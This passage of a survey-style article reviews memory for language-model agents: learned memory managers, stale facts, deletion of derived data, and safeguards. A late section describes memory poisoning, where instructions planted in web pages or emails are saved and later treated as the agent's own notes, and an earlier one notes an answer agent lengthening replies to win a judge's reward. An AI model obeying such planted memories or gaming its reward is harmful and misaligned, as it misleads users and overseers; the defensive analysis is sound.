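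Across all 1,300 expressions, the agent reduced GLM-4.5-Air's mathematical errors from 341 to 126, but cut-off or badly formatted answers rose from 11 to 90. The agent made many calls to the model where the baseline made one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the memory from that of splitting up the work.

None of these models is close to today's frontier. Some evidence comes from Recursive Language Models, which explore a long document with code. They read fragments, call themselves on smaller questions and collect the results. According to *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026), they still performed well on a test with a million tokens, where models that read everything at once got much worse. That test measures how well models handle long inputs more than how well they reuse stored results. In the PRO-LONG experiments, running Python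 on the log helped GPT-5.5 far more than writing its own files did.

For problems like knapsack, a current agent would write a program that can keep intermediate results in its own variables. A memory that the model controls is more useful for results that a program can't quickly recompute, such as the outcome of an overnight experiment. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much of this kind of work a frontier model avoids repeating when it has a memory.

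## How models learn what to write and when to read

A model can reuse the outcome of an overnight experiment only if it saved the outcome at the time. With any writable memory, whether a table of triples or a folder of notes, the model has to decide what to save before it knows what anyone will ask. Developers have tried four ways of getting a model to decide well.

| Approach | What guides the decision | Training signal |
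|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Written instructions | None; a developer revises the prompt |
| Supervised examples | Commands from annotators or a stronger model | How probable the model finds the demonstrated command |
| Pretraining with lookups | Facts that another model marked in the training text | Prediction of the text and the queries, but not of the returned facts |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's own attempts | A score for the result, such as a correct answer |

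### Prompts, examples and pretraining

Mem0 relies on prompting. According to the survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), it fetches the stored entries most similar to a new fact, then has a language model choose whether to add the fact, update or delete an entry, or change nothing. The model gets no feedback on whether its earlier choices led to correct answers.

*Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an untrained model updating its memory incorrectly. In a LoCoMo conversation, a man named Andrew says that he has adopted a dog called Buddy, and later that he has adopted another called Scout. The model treated the second statement as a contradiction of the first. It deleted two entries about Buddy and added one about Scout, so its memory recorded only one dog.

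Supervised training makes a model more likely to issue the commands it is shown, and MemLLM's examples came from annotated Wikipedia passages. Conversations don't come with these annotations, and Yan and colleagues consider labeling every memory operation impractical. But a stronger model can generate the labels, and Yan and colleagues used GPT-5 to do this for one of their baselines.

Zhao and colleagues moved the supervision into pretraining by adding lookups for facts that a separate model had marked in the text. The loss excludes the returned values, so a sentence about a birth date trains the network to look up the date rather than predict it. The lookups more than doubled the share of correct statements in biographies, but the network learned only when to read, because the marking model had already decided what went into the database. If the marking model missed a fact, the network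 wasn't trained to look it up.

### Memory-R1

Reinforcement learning needs no example of the right command, only a way to score the result. Memory-R1 applies it to two copies of a model with seven or eight billion weights, a memory manager that writes and an answer agent that reads. For each new fact from a conversation, a program fetches related entries, and the manager picks one of four operations:

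- ADD creates a new entry.
- UPDATE rewrites an existing entry, for instance to merge it with the new fact.
- DELETE removes an entry.
- NOOP changes nothing.

During the manager's training, the answer agent's weights stay fixed. It answers a question from the changed store, and the manager receives a reward of 1 if the answer matches the reference exactly and 0 if it doesn't. The better of two training algorithms, GRPO, has the manager try the same decision several times and compares each reward r with the group:

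Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / standard deviation of r

Training makes an operation more likely if its A is positive and less likely if its A is negative. Suppose the manager tries all four operations on the news about Scout, and the question is how many dogs Andrew adopted. Updating the existing entry to name both dogs leads to the right answer, and so does adding a separate entry for Scout. Deleting Buddy's entry or changing nothing leads to a wrong answer. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so A is +1 for the first two operations and −1 for the others. Training therefore doesn't favor a single updated entry over two separate ones.

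The answer agent then learns from the same kind of reward. It receives 60 retrieved memories, picks out the relevant ones and uses them to answer the question.

The training set is tiny, with 152 questions that apparently all concern one of LoCoMo's ten conversations. The test set has 1,307. In the results below, F1 measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference, and the judge is a language model that grades correctness:

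| Method | F1, Llama 3.1 8B | Judge, Llama 3.1 8B | F1, Qwen 2.5 7B | Judge, Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 (prompting) | 30.4 | 45.7 | 30.6 | 53.3 |
| Imitation of GPT-5 | 42.8 | 58.8 | 39.5 | 61.1 |
| Memory-R1 with PPO | 41.1 | 57.5 | 41.7 | 59.5 |
| Memory-R1 with GRPO | 45.0 | 62.7 | 43.1 | 61.5 |

Imitating GPT-5 accounts for most of the large lead over Mem0 that the paper emphasizes. On the judge's score, reinforcement learning adds four points to imitation with Llama and less than half a point with Qwen, and the older algorithm, PPO, does worse than imitation with both models. The results are therefore good evidence that training helps, but only weak evidence that reinforcement learning improves on imitation. Much of the gain also comes from better reading. With an untrained answer agent, the Llama system's judge score was 47.8.

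Models learn to do whatever the reward measures. When Yan and colleagues rewarded the answer agent for the judge's approval instead of an exact match, its judge score under PPO rose from 57.5 to 63.6, but its F1 fell from 41.1 to 33.7 because its answers got longer. For example, when asked whether two men had studied together, the agent added a sentence of explanation instead of answering only "Yes".

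An exact-match reward also misses errors that no question tests. In one example the paper presents as a success, Joanna is allergic to most reptiles and has just learned that she is also allergic to cockroaches. The trained manager kept her fondness for turtles, which the untrained one had deleted, but it recorded her allergy as "most reptiles, including turtles and cockroaches".

*Fortunate Recall* (2026) ran a manager with Memory-R1's published prompts on 1,400 sessions and counted 65,411 operations. Of these, 7.8% were additions, 1.7% updates and 1.2% deletions, and the other 89.3% changed nothing. The paper takes this as a sign that the manager correctly recognized facts it already had. But the manager returns the whole list of retrieved entries each time, so many of the "no change" operations may be old entries it had no reason to change.

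### Credit for a write that pays off later

In Memory-R1, the manager performs one operation, and a question that depends on it comes next. But in real use, many sessions and other writes may come between a write and the first question that depends on it.

Suppose a user mentions in March that her son Leo is allergic to peanuts. In April she gives the date of his birthday party, and in June she asks which of two cakes to order. The model goes through this history three times in training, with a reward only for the answer in June:

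| Attempt | March | April | June | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stores the allergy | Adds the party date | Right | +1.41 |
| 2 | Stores the allergy | Overwrites the allergy with the date | Wrong | −0.71 |
| 3 | Stores nothing | Adds the party date | Wrong | −0.71 |

In attempt 2, training discourages the March write even though it was correct. Attempts 1 and 3 do the same thing in April, but training encourages it in one and discourages it in the other. Such errors partly average out over many attempts, but the model has to go through the whole history again in each one.

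*Memory-R2* (Yan, Bahloul and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by saving the store as it was before a session and rerunning only that session several times. All reruns start from the same memory, so they can be compared fairly. Their reward depends on questions whose evidence comes from that session. Some of the training signal still comes from complete runs, with each question's result credited to the session that contained the evidence.

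In the example, April's reruns would get credit for recording the party date whatever happened in March. But the method misses the mistake in attempt 2, overwriting the allergy. That mistake doesn't affect questions about April, so it doesn't lower the April session's score, and the complete run attributes the loss to March, where the evidence was. Only a question that draws on both months would reveal the mistake.

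With everything else equal, the reruns still raised F1 on LoCoMo from 46.6 to 49.7 and cut the share of necessary evidence missing from the store from 10.2% to 6.7%. The length of the training histories mattered far more. Yan, Bahloul and colleagues started with histories of up to eight sessions and moved on to 16 and then 32. When they trained on 32 sessions from the start, F1 peaked at 47 and then fell to 27, and more than 70% of the necessary evidence was missing by the end. Early mistakes had damaged the store that all later sessions depended on.

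They also trained the two halves of the writing process separately. F1 was 45.3 with only the manager trained and 28.3 with only the model that extracts facts from the conversation trained. The paper concludes that extraction is the more fragile half when left untrained, but these numbers suggest that the manager is.

### Other sets of operations

Memory-R1 splits writing and reading between two models and leaves the search to a fixed program. Later systems divide the work differently.

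According to Hu and colleagues, Mem-alpha (2025) uses one trained agent to build the whole memory, which consists of a core summary, general facts and dated events. *MMLA* (2026) describes a reward based on whether the finished memory leads to correct answers, how compact it is, and whether each action has a valid command and useful content. The command check gives the model some feedback immediately, long before it receives a question.

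*AtomMem* (2026) makes reading a learned operation too. It has four commands (create, read, update and delete), each in a fixed XML format. The model reads by writing a query in ordinary words, which returns the closest entries from a vector database, and it updates or deletes an entry by giving its identifier. *Uni-Mem* (2026) adds a command to finish, and uses one model both to build the store and to search it. The model can check what the store already contains on a subject before writing about it, and can search again if the first results are poor.

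The Unified Memory Agent, the system in *Learning to Remember*, also writes and answers with a single model. It maintains a short core summary, which is always in the context, and a larger bank of entries. In training, the model builds several versions of the memory from the same text and answers the same set of questions with each. A version's reward is its average result plus a score for tool use. If the model answers seven of ten questions correctly with one version and four with another, the averages of 0.7 and 0.4 distinguish the versions much better than a single question could, but they don't show which write caused the difference.

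### Rewards for individual actions

In *All-in-One Memory*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) score every action. Their system, AiO-Mem, divides the history into events, each linked to the original text. When a question arrives, a model with four billion parameters can search the events, add a note, skip the results or stop. Another model then answers from the notes.

A third model grades each action from 1 to 100. It first learned from rules that check whether an action found or recorded evidence that annotators had marked as necessary. It then learned to prefer the grades of a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which can also detect notes that cite the right passage but misstate it. The final answer doesn't affect the reward.

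The system averages the grades within each type of action, then averages those results to get the reward. Suppose an attempt has five searches graded 80, two notes graded 60 and one decision to stop, graded 20 because it came too soon. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the three averages are 0.80, 0.60 and 0.19, which gives a reward of 0.53. A plain average over the eight actions would be 0.67, because the five good searches would outweigh the bad stop.

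| System | Basis of the reward | F1 on LoCoMo |
|---|---|---|
| MEM1 | Final answer | 25.7 |
| MemAgent | Final answer | 33.8 |
| AiO-Mem's base model | No training | 55.8 |
| Mem-T | Later results, traced back to earlier steps | 58.7 |
| AiO-Mem | Each action | 61.0 |

AiO-Mem beats the two systems with final-answer rewards by 27 and 35 points. Most of that lead can't come from the reward, because the base model was 22 points ahead of MemAgent before any training. Rewarding individual actions added 5.2 points to the base model's score. Wang, Lin and colleagues report no run of AiO-Mem with a reward for the final answer alone, so the best controlled estimate of the gain from finer credit is still the three points from Memory-R2.

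AiO-Mem also has an easier task than the other systems. It receives the question before it writes anything, and its notes serve only that question, while the collection of events doesn't change. It therefore has no memory unit in the sense used here and avoids the credit problem. The grading rules also depend on marked evidence, which LoCoMo provides but ordinary conversations lack.

### File skills as memory skills

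All the systems above teach a model new commands. *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, November 2026) instead builds on a skill models already have, working with files on a command line. The agent has a folder that lasts for the whole task. When the context window is nearly full, the agent must write the state of its work to a file. The system then clears the context and leaves only the path to that file, so the agent has to open it to continue.

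They train the agent by on-policy distillation, which combines features of imitation and reinforcement learning. The small student model attempts the task itself. A larger teacher with fixed weights then computes how probable it would have found each token x that the student produced:

A = log q(x) − log p(x)

Here q is the teacher's probability and p the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, A is +1.10 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.05, A is −1.39. Every word of a saved note gets a score as soon as the attempt is over, so training doesn't have to infer each word's contribution from the final result of the task.

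The student, Qwen3.5-4B, practiced in five environments over 6,400 attempts, with the 27-billion-weight Qwen3.8 as teacher. An earlier method from the same group uses the same files but learns from task rewards:

| Environment | Task | Before training | Task rewards | Distillation | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Six purchases that depend on earlier ones | 77.3 | 85.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
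| Coding | Repairing software | 27.3 | 32.0 | 37.5 | 63.3 |
| AutoResearch | Developing a machine learning model | 46.1 | 38.3 | 64.1 | 83.6 |
| General | Office documents and business systems | 39.8 | 68.8 | 81.2 | 93.0 |
| Visual | Building a website | 36.0 | 46.5 | 40.2 | 40.3 |
| Average | | 45.3 | 54.2 | 64.6 | 76.0 |

The scores are percentages of tasks completed, except for Visual, which is a quality score. Visual is also the only environment where task rewards did better. The student already matched its teacher there, so it could improve further through task rewards but not by learning from the teacher.

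The gain depends on learning what to write. When Luo and colleagues excluded memory-file tokens from the training loss, most of the improvement disappeared. Excluding the same number of random tokens instead had little effect, and the average was 63.3.

They also gave the same student six dedicated memory tools in place of files, or had it compact its context. Either change lowered the score by 16 to 17 points, nearly all of the 19-point gain. Before training, memory actions made up 21.6% of the student's actions with files, 7.8% with the dedicated tools and 5.9% with compaction, so the student had much less to learn from in the last two setups. The teacher was also worse at recognizing a relevant note in the unfamiliar formats. A rival method with its own memory protocol scored zero in all five environments because the student never completed a task, so the teacher had no successful behavior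 to reinforce. After some supervised examples of the protocol, the same method averaged 51.8.

This is the best evidence so far for general tools over special commands, and it fits Ronacher's finding that some Claude models struggled with an unfamiliar edit format. However, it supports using familiar tools rather than files in particular. A company that trains its own models can make any command familiar, as MemLLM did on a small scale with supervised examples. For everyone else, a special command language has to be useful enough to justify the effort of teaching it. The experiments also cover only one teacher and students with at most nine billion weights.

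### Transfer to new tasks, longer histories and other models

A policy trained on a few LoCoMo conversations might have learned only what LoCoMo asks about. The results so far suggest that it learns more than that. Memory-R1, trained on LoCoMo alone, also improved on LongMemEval and another set of conversations. AiO-Mem scored 74.7 on average across nine tasks of a different benchmark, compared with 66.4 for the best rival. With Memory-R2, F1 rose from 27.9 to 50.6 on a version of LongMemEval that includes only the sessions with relevant evidence. (The paper gives exactly the same score, 50.60, for LoCoMo, so one of the two may be a slip.)

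All of these tests consist mainly of questions about a text or conversation. The distilled coding agent faced a bigger change. Its 4B version improved from 23.1% to 30.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, and from 11.2% to 18.1% on the software test SWE-Bench Pro V2. But the teacher scored every token, including ordinary code, so the student may simply have improved at programming in general.

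There is less evidence on longer histories. Memory-R2 trained on up to 32 sessions, about as many as a LoCoMo conversation has, and it collapsed without a gradual start, which shows how quickly errors can build up. None of these studies tests a learned memory writer over hundreds of sessions.

A store may also remain in use longer than the model that filled it. Memory-R2 tested its trained writer with different readers. Training the writer raised F1 from 26.4 to 45.2 when an untrained 7B model read the store, and from 30.6 to 49.7 when GPT-OSS-120B did, so more than one model could use the notes.

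In *Rosetta Memory*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied several models sharing a memory during one task. They trained two small models, a writer and a reader, as go-betweens. The writer turns one model's notes into neutral facts, and the reader rewrites them to suit the next model, based on a short profile of it. In one example, the task was to find which of two films has the younger director. GPT-5.4 mini had noted one director's birth year and that it still needed to look up the other's. The writer combined this note with the newly retrieved evidence into a plain record of both films, directors and birth years. The reader presented that record as a table to a Gemini model and as a chain of reasoning steps to a Claude model.

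For training, the researchers ran tasks with mixed teams of six models, kept the most successful attempts and trained the go-betweens to imitate them. They chose models for the teams partly by how little the go-betweens had helped each one so far:

gain = score with the go-betweens − score with all notes simply pasted in

Without this subtraction, a strong model would appear well served even if the go-betweens did nothing for it.

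| Test | Questions | Best other method | Rosetta Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 159 | 66.0% | 79.9% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 67 | 49.3% | 59.7% |
| MuSiQue | 62 | 24.2% | 37.1% |

The profiles were essential. When every model had the same profile, accuracy on HotpotQA fell to 51.6%, below the 64.2% from pasting in all the notes. The researchers then replaced up to six of the models with ones that the go-betweens had never trained with, including models from DeepSeek and xAI. Rosetta Memory still had the highest F1 of the three methods on 2WikiMultihopQA, no matter how many models were replaced, and in most cases on MuSiQue.

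These tests are small, and the lead on 2WikiMultihopQA is about seven questions. The tasks also take only a few steps, so they provide little evidence about handing months of notes to a new model. Even in these short tasks, the writer sometimes preserved another model's uncertainty or copied a premature answer into the memory, and the reader sometimes cut a fact that a weaker model needed.

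## Keeping stored information correct and safe

Supporters of explicit memory have argued since RET-LLM that people can read it and correct it item by item. But a readable store does not guarantee that a correction will work, as MemLLM's 78% success rate on edited questions showed. Correction can mean adding a fact, replacing one that has changed, deleting one, or removing whatever the system derived from it, and a store that makes one of these operations easy may make another hard.

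Suppose a clinic's assistant stores a note on Monday that patient 52 is allergic to penicillin. That evening it writes a summary of her record that mentions the allergy. On Tuesday it reads the summary and adds a line to her care plan, "Do not prescribe amoxicillin" (a type of penicillin). On Wednesday the clinic discovers that the note was about another patient and deletes it. The summary and care plan stay the same, and a search for "penicillin" finds the summary but not the care plan. A doctor may then avoid the best drug for her because of the deleted note.

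| Operation | Keyed fact store | Free-text notes |
|---|---|---|
| Add | Create a row: patient 52, allergy, penicillin | Write a sentence in her file |
| Replace | Overwrite the value under "patient 52, allergy" | Find and edit every sentence about the allergy |
| Delete | Remove the row | Remove the sentence |
| Remove what the system derived | Find the rows that came from this one | Find the notes that came from this one and rewrite them |

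A key makes the middle two operations easier, although overwriting is wrong if the patient has two allergies. A key doesn't help with the last operation, for which both kinds of store need provenance, a record of where each item came from.

### Recognizing that a fact has changed

Before a system can replace a fact, it has to recognize that the old and new statements are about the same thing. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how hard this is using real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rides for. The statements enter the store in order, and 468 questions then ask for current values.

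A store that kept every statement and searched by similarity ranked an outdated one first 53% of the time. For example, the outdated statement "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" matches a question about Sagan's current team about as well as the newer statement does. A store that used the full name as a key and overwrote the old statement ranked the current one first 97% of the time.

That success depended on every statement repeating the full name. When later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for the politician Marcelo Ebrard, the figure fell to 17%, because the store no longer connected updates with the entries they should replace. Matching names by similar spelling when storing statements and when looking up questions brought it back to 83%. A list of known aliases raised it to 91%. The statements were template sentences, and conversations full of pronouns and nicknames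 would be harder.

Ranking the right statement first isn't enough either. Murshed compared two stores that returned the same first result for every question, but one of them also returned old versions further down:

| Model answering | Without old versions | With old versions | With old versions and dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 98.3% | 32.7% | 98.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 97.9% | 68.4% | 95.7% |

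Showing the year of each statement therefore helped nearly as much as removing the old ones, and it takes almost no extra work. It only works if the store has correct dates.

New information can make a stored fact outdated without mentioning it. If a user who cycles to work says that she has broken her leg, the note about cycling no longer holds, although the two statements share hardly any words. *STALE* (2026) tests whether agents notice such cases, and *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that they frequently act on the outdated memory. The latter is a survey of agents whose behavior depends on information from earlier sessions.

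### When memory does worse than no memory

An outdated entry can do more harm than an empty store. In an August 2026 study, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, had a simulated agent choose a tool for each of 160 tasks. A hidden rule determined which tool worked. For 40 of the tasks the rule reversed, so that the tool that used to work now failed. The agent received no warning and found out only whether each attempt succeeded. These are the average success rates during the reversal, over 50 runs:

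| Memory | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.309 |
| Append-only, with every entry still in use | 0.210 |
| Latest write for each kind of task | 0.210 |
| Clears itself after failures | 0.796 |
| TEPA, which retires contradicted entries | 0.950 |
| TEPA with retirement switched off | 0.211 |

Both simple memories contained an entry recommending the old tool, and the agent kept following it. Without a memory, the agent chose afresh each time and was sometimes right. Keeping only the latest write didn't help because this version recorded only successes. The agent mostly failed while following the old entry, so it rarely had a new success to replace that entry.

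TEPA counts how many outcomes support an entry (s) and how many contradict it (f), and estimates the chance that the entry is still valid:

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

The system retires an entry if q drops below 0.3 after at least five outcomes, or if the recent success rate drops below 0.34 after at least three. The second rule is important for well-established entries because, after ten successes, it would take 25 failures to push q below 0.3, but a few failures in a row trigger the second rule. Retired entries stay in an archive that people can inspect, but the agent no longer retrieves them. A success rate of 0.950 means two failures in 40 tasks, and most of the failures came right after the reversal.

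The numbers are weak evidence of how often real agents get stuck like this, because a fixed program made the choices. A language model might well try another tool after failing twice. The table also shows that the crude rule of clearing the memory after failures achieves most of the improvement.

In another test, the new facts appeared directly in the text and a language model answered the questions. Keeping the latest write scored 0.890, the same as TEPA, while append-only memory scored 0.583. So the latest-write rule works poorly mainly when an agent has to infer a change from its own failures. When user preferences reversed, append-only memory scored 0.138, compared with 0.837 for no memory. The best version of TEPA did about as well overall as no memory, so in that test it avoided the harm of append-only memory but added no benefit.

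TEPA also needs accurate keys. When 20% of them were wrong, its score during the reversal fell to 0.777. On questions that combine several facts, it scored 0.040, lower than append-only memory at 0.080.

### Old facts that stay in use

Like TEPA, many systems keep outdated facts but mark them as invalid. This preserves the history, but the marks only help if the search uses them. In Murshed's test, Graphiti, an open-source memory that stores dated facts in a graph, marked 157 of 179 replaced facts. Its default search didn't use the marks and ranked the current fact first only 35% of the time. When the search used them, the figure rose to 83%.

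In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five memory systems a revoked company policy and its replacement. In one scenario, the old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release. Two systems returned both policies and ranked the revoked one higher in every scenario. Agents using these systems took the action forbidden by the new policy in more than 40% of trials. One of the two systems, Mem0, did this only with a non-default setting.

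A system that deletes old facts may also delete ones it should keep. Murshed rebuilt ERASE, a published method in which a model checks the five closest stored facts whenever a new one arrives, and keeps, rewrites or deletes each of them. With GLM-4.6 making the decisions, the search ranked the current fact first 95% of the time. With the smaller Qwen model, it did so 85% of the time, and for 13% of the facts it no longer returned any version. The Qwen model had deleted facts about people whom the new statement didn't mention.

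Developers should also check that their system still works as its documentation describes. Murshed found that version 2.0.11 of Mem0 no longer has the step in which a model decides whether a new fact should update an old one.

### Deleting what came from a deleted fact

Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) recreated the medical note scenario in *AfterDeleteBench*, using invented secret codes. An agent received a code, the system copied it into a summary, and the researchers deleted the original message. When then asked a single direct question, Qwen2.5 7B revealed the code about two thirds of the time. An otherwise identical agent that had never received the code never produced it.

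The summary was a word-for-word copy, so the code was certain to survive in it. In a second experiment, the memory held only the parts of each code in separate entries, and the rule for combining them was public. Three models still reconstructed between 62% and 99% of the codes. Recovery fell to zero when the system removed or rebuilt every summary that drew on the deleted message. This required a complete record of each summary's sources, which the benchmark provided but many real systems lack.

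Commercial chatbots have similar gaps. A September 2026 paper by Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, gives examples from three of them:

- ChatGPT mentioned a fact again in the next exchange after the user had asked it to forget it.
- Copilot removed a fact from its saved memories but still used it, because it remained in the chat history.
- In Gemini, the user deleted the messages that mentioned Paris, but later replies still gave away where the user lived.

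These are single conversations, so they don't show how often deletion fails. Ohrimenko proposes a strict definition of success. Deleting a message m must also remove every reply that the model generated with m in its context, every reply that drew on those replies, and so on:

Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′), for every m′ that had m in its context

For the clinic, this set contains the note, the summary and the line about amoxicillin. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, records these links in a graph and deletes everything reachable from m. If every reply had the whole conversation in its context, deleting the first message would mean deleting everything after it. DeLLM therefore gives the model at most five relevant earlier messages for each reply.

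She tested it with 100 invented people. The scores below, with GPT-4.1 nano, are for questions about facts that the user had asked the system to delete:

| System | Correct before deletion | Correct after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 1% | 1% |
| Full conversation, with a request to forget | 100% | 96% |
| DeLLM | 100% | 2.5% |

DeLLM still answered every question about the remaining facts. To forget as thoroughly as DeLLM, a method that deletes all messages similar to the unwanted one had to delete so much that accuracy on the remaining facts fell to 26%.

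DeLLM's short contexts can lower its scores. On one set of conversations, it scored 79% and a model with the full history scored 84%, although DeLLM did better on a set with longer messages. DeLLM also doesn't link a user's own messages to each other, so if someone deletes "I live in Paris", an earlier remark about running along the Seine may remain.

A deletion that hides everything from the model may still leave copies on disk. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) found that when Mem0 deletes a memory, it writes the old text into a history table. Backups and unused parts of a database can hold further copies. The paper's solution encrypts each memory with a key that depends on the keys of everything the model read when it wrote that memory. Destroying a memory's key then also makes every memory derived from it unreadable, wherever the copies are. An attacker with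 all the files and the current keys recovered 70 of 71 secrets after ordinary deletion, 67 when each memory had its own independent key, and none with the linked keys.

The drawback is that harmless memories disappear too. If users delete a random share p of their messages, a memory whose writer had read f messages survives with probability

(1 − p)ᶠ

When users delete 1% of messages, a note based on four messages has a 4% chance of disappearing, and a summary based on 130 has a 73% chance. Measured losses were similar, at 3.8% for notes on four messages and 73.0% for summaries of whole sessions. The system can rebuild lost notes and summaries from the remaining messages, but this takes another model call for each affected session. This is a good reason to use short notes with few sources, which also produced better answers in the study.

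### The comparison with weights and full records

Information is easier to delete from an explicit memory than from weights, because nobody can trace which weights came from one message. But deleting a fact from a store does not affect what the model learned in training. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to test whether a deleted fact remains in the weights or can still be recovered from the database. The researchers delete a fact from a database of triples, then ask the model about it with database access on and off. A correct answer with access off suggests that the fact is in the weights, while a correct answer only with access on suggests that it came from other entries in the database. After deletion, a private note that was never in the training data can leak only through those other entries.

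A full record is easy to inspect but can be hard to correct. An append-only log would keep the withdrawn allergy note even after the clinic corrected it. Some logs also prevent anyone from changing past entries, to guard against tampering. Ding and colleagues point out that such a log is incompatible with a legal right to erasure.

Privacy also depends on who decides what goes into the store. An audit of 2,050 entries from real assistants' memories found that the systems had created 96% of them without the user's authorization. In another study, the users interviewed only partly understood how such memory works and wanted to review, edit and delete individual entries. The main assistants now offer some of these controls, but their public documentation rarely explains which memories came from which others.

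### False memories that someone plants

A web page or email can contain a false claim or an instruction meant for the agent. The effect normally ends with the session unless the agent saves the text, in which case it comes back in later sessions. By then the original source is no longer in the context, and the entry looks like one of the agent's own notes. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an outside claim can reappear as the agent's own experience or as a lesson from several episodes. Screening new requests does not remove the saved text, because it is already in the store.

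Provenance records, which show where each memory came from, help if the platform maintains them. A model may leave out the source when it summarizes a page. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a system that checks the origin of the relevant memories before a risky action. The system prevented memories from outside sources alone from authorizing any of the high-risk actions in the test.

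However, a record of where a claim came from cannot show that the claim is true. *MutMem* (2026), which uses digital signatures to show who authorized each change, notes that "a false claim can be correctly signed". The revoked policies in the test by Shen and colleagues would also pass an origin check, because they did come from the company.

Write permissions limit where false information can end up. An agent that reads web pages can't corrupt a read-only store of company rules, but it needs somewhere to save what it learns, and that store remains exposed. Human reviewers can catch a strange instruction before it takes effect, but they would probably miss a plausible false date unless they checked the source, and few people will read thousands of notes.

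### Audit logs, rollback and scheduled review

Anthropic's memory for Managed Agents includes several of these safeguards. Anthropic says an audit log shows which agent and session a memory came from, and that developers can restore an earlier version or redact content from the history. Redaction partly resolves the conflict between keeping a log and erasing data. In the clinic's case, the log would help staff find the session that produced the summary, but Anthropic doesn't mention in its announcement any links from a memory to others based on it.

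Rollback has limits too. Restoring Sunday's version of the patient's file would discard correct information from Tuesday, and it wouldn't undo a prescription already issued. An agent that restarts from an earlier state may also repeat an action, such as a payment.

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a scheduled review called "dreaming" in May, as a research preview. Dreaming searches past sessions and memory stores for recurring mistakes and shared preferences, then reorganizes the memory. Developers can let it make changes automatically or approve them first. Approval seems wise for anything important, since a model that condenses notes can drop a rule, as the compaction tests showed. Merging many sessions also gives each memory more sources, which makes later deletion harder. It could also spread a false entry from one session to every agent that shares the store.

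The published evidence is about performance. Harvey, which uses the service for legal work, reported that completion rates in its tests rose about sixfold with dreaming. Neither announcement covers how often the review introduces or removes errors, or how well the log and rollback work after something goes wrong.

Academic research has not filled the gap. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works by the operations they deal with, and one work can count toward several:

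| Operation | Works | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving | 269 | 62% |
| Writing | 200 | 46% |
| Updating | 127 | 29% |
| Auditing | 88 | 20% |
| Forgetting | 66 | 15% |
| Rolling back | 27 | 6% |

Among the 435 works the survey collected, the share on auditing, forgetting or rollback has grown from 12% to 46% since 2023. The collection isn't a random sample, and it probably overstates the share of work on deletion, permissions and rollback because the survey team made extra searches for those topics. None of the works reports how often a system recovers after its memory becomes corrupted, or what resources the recovery takes.
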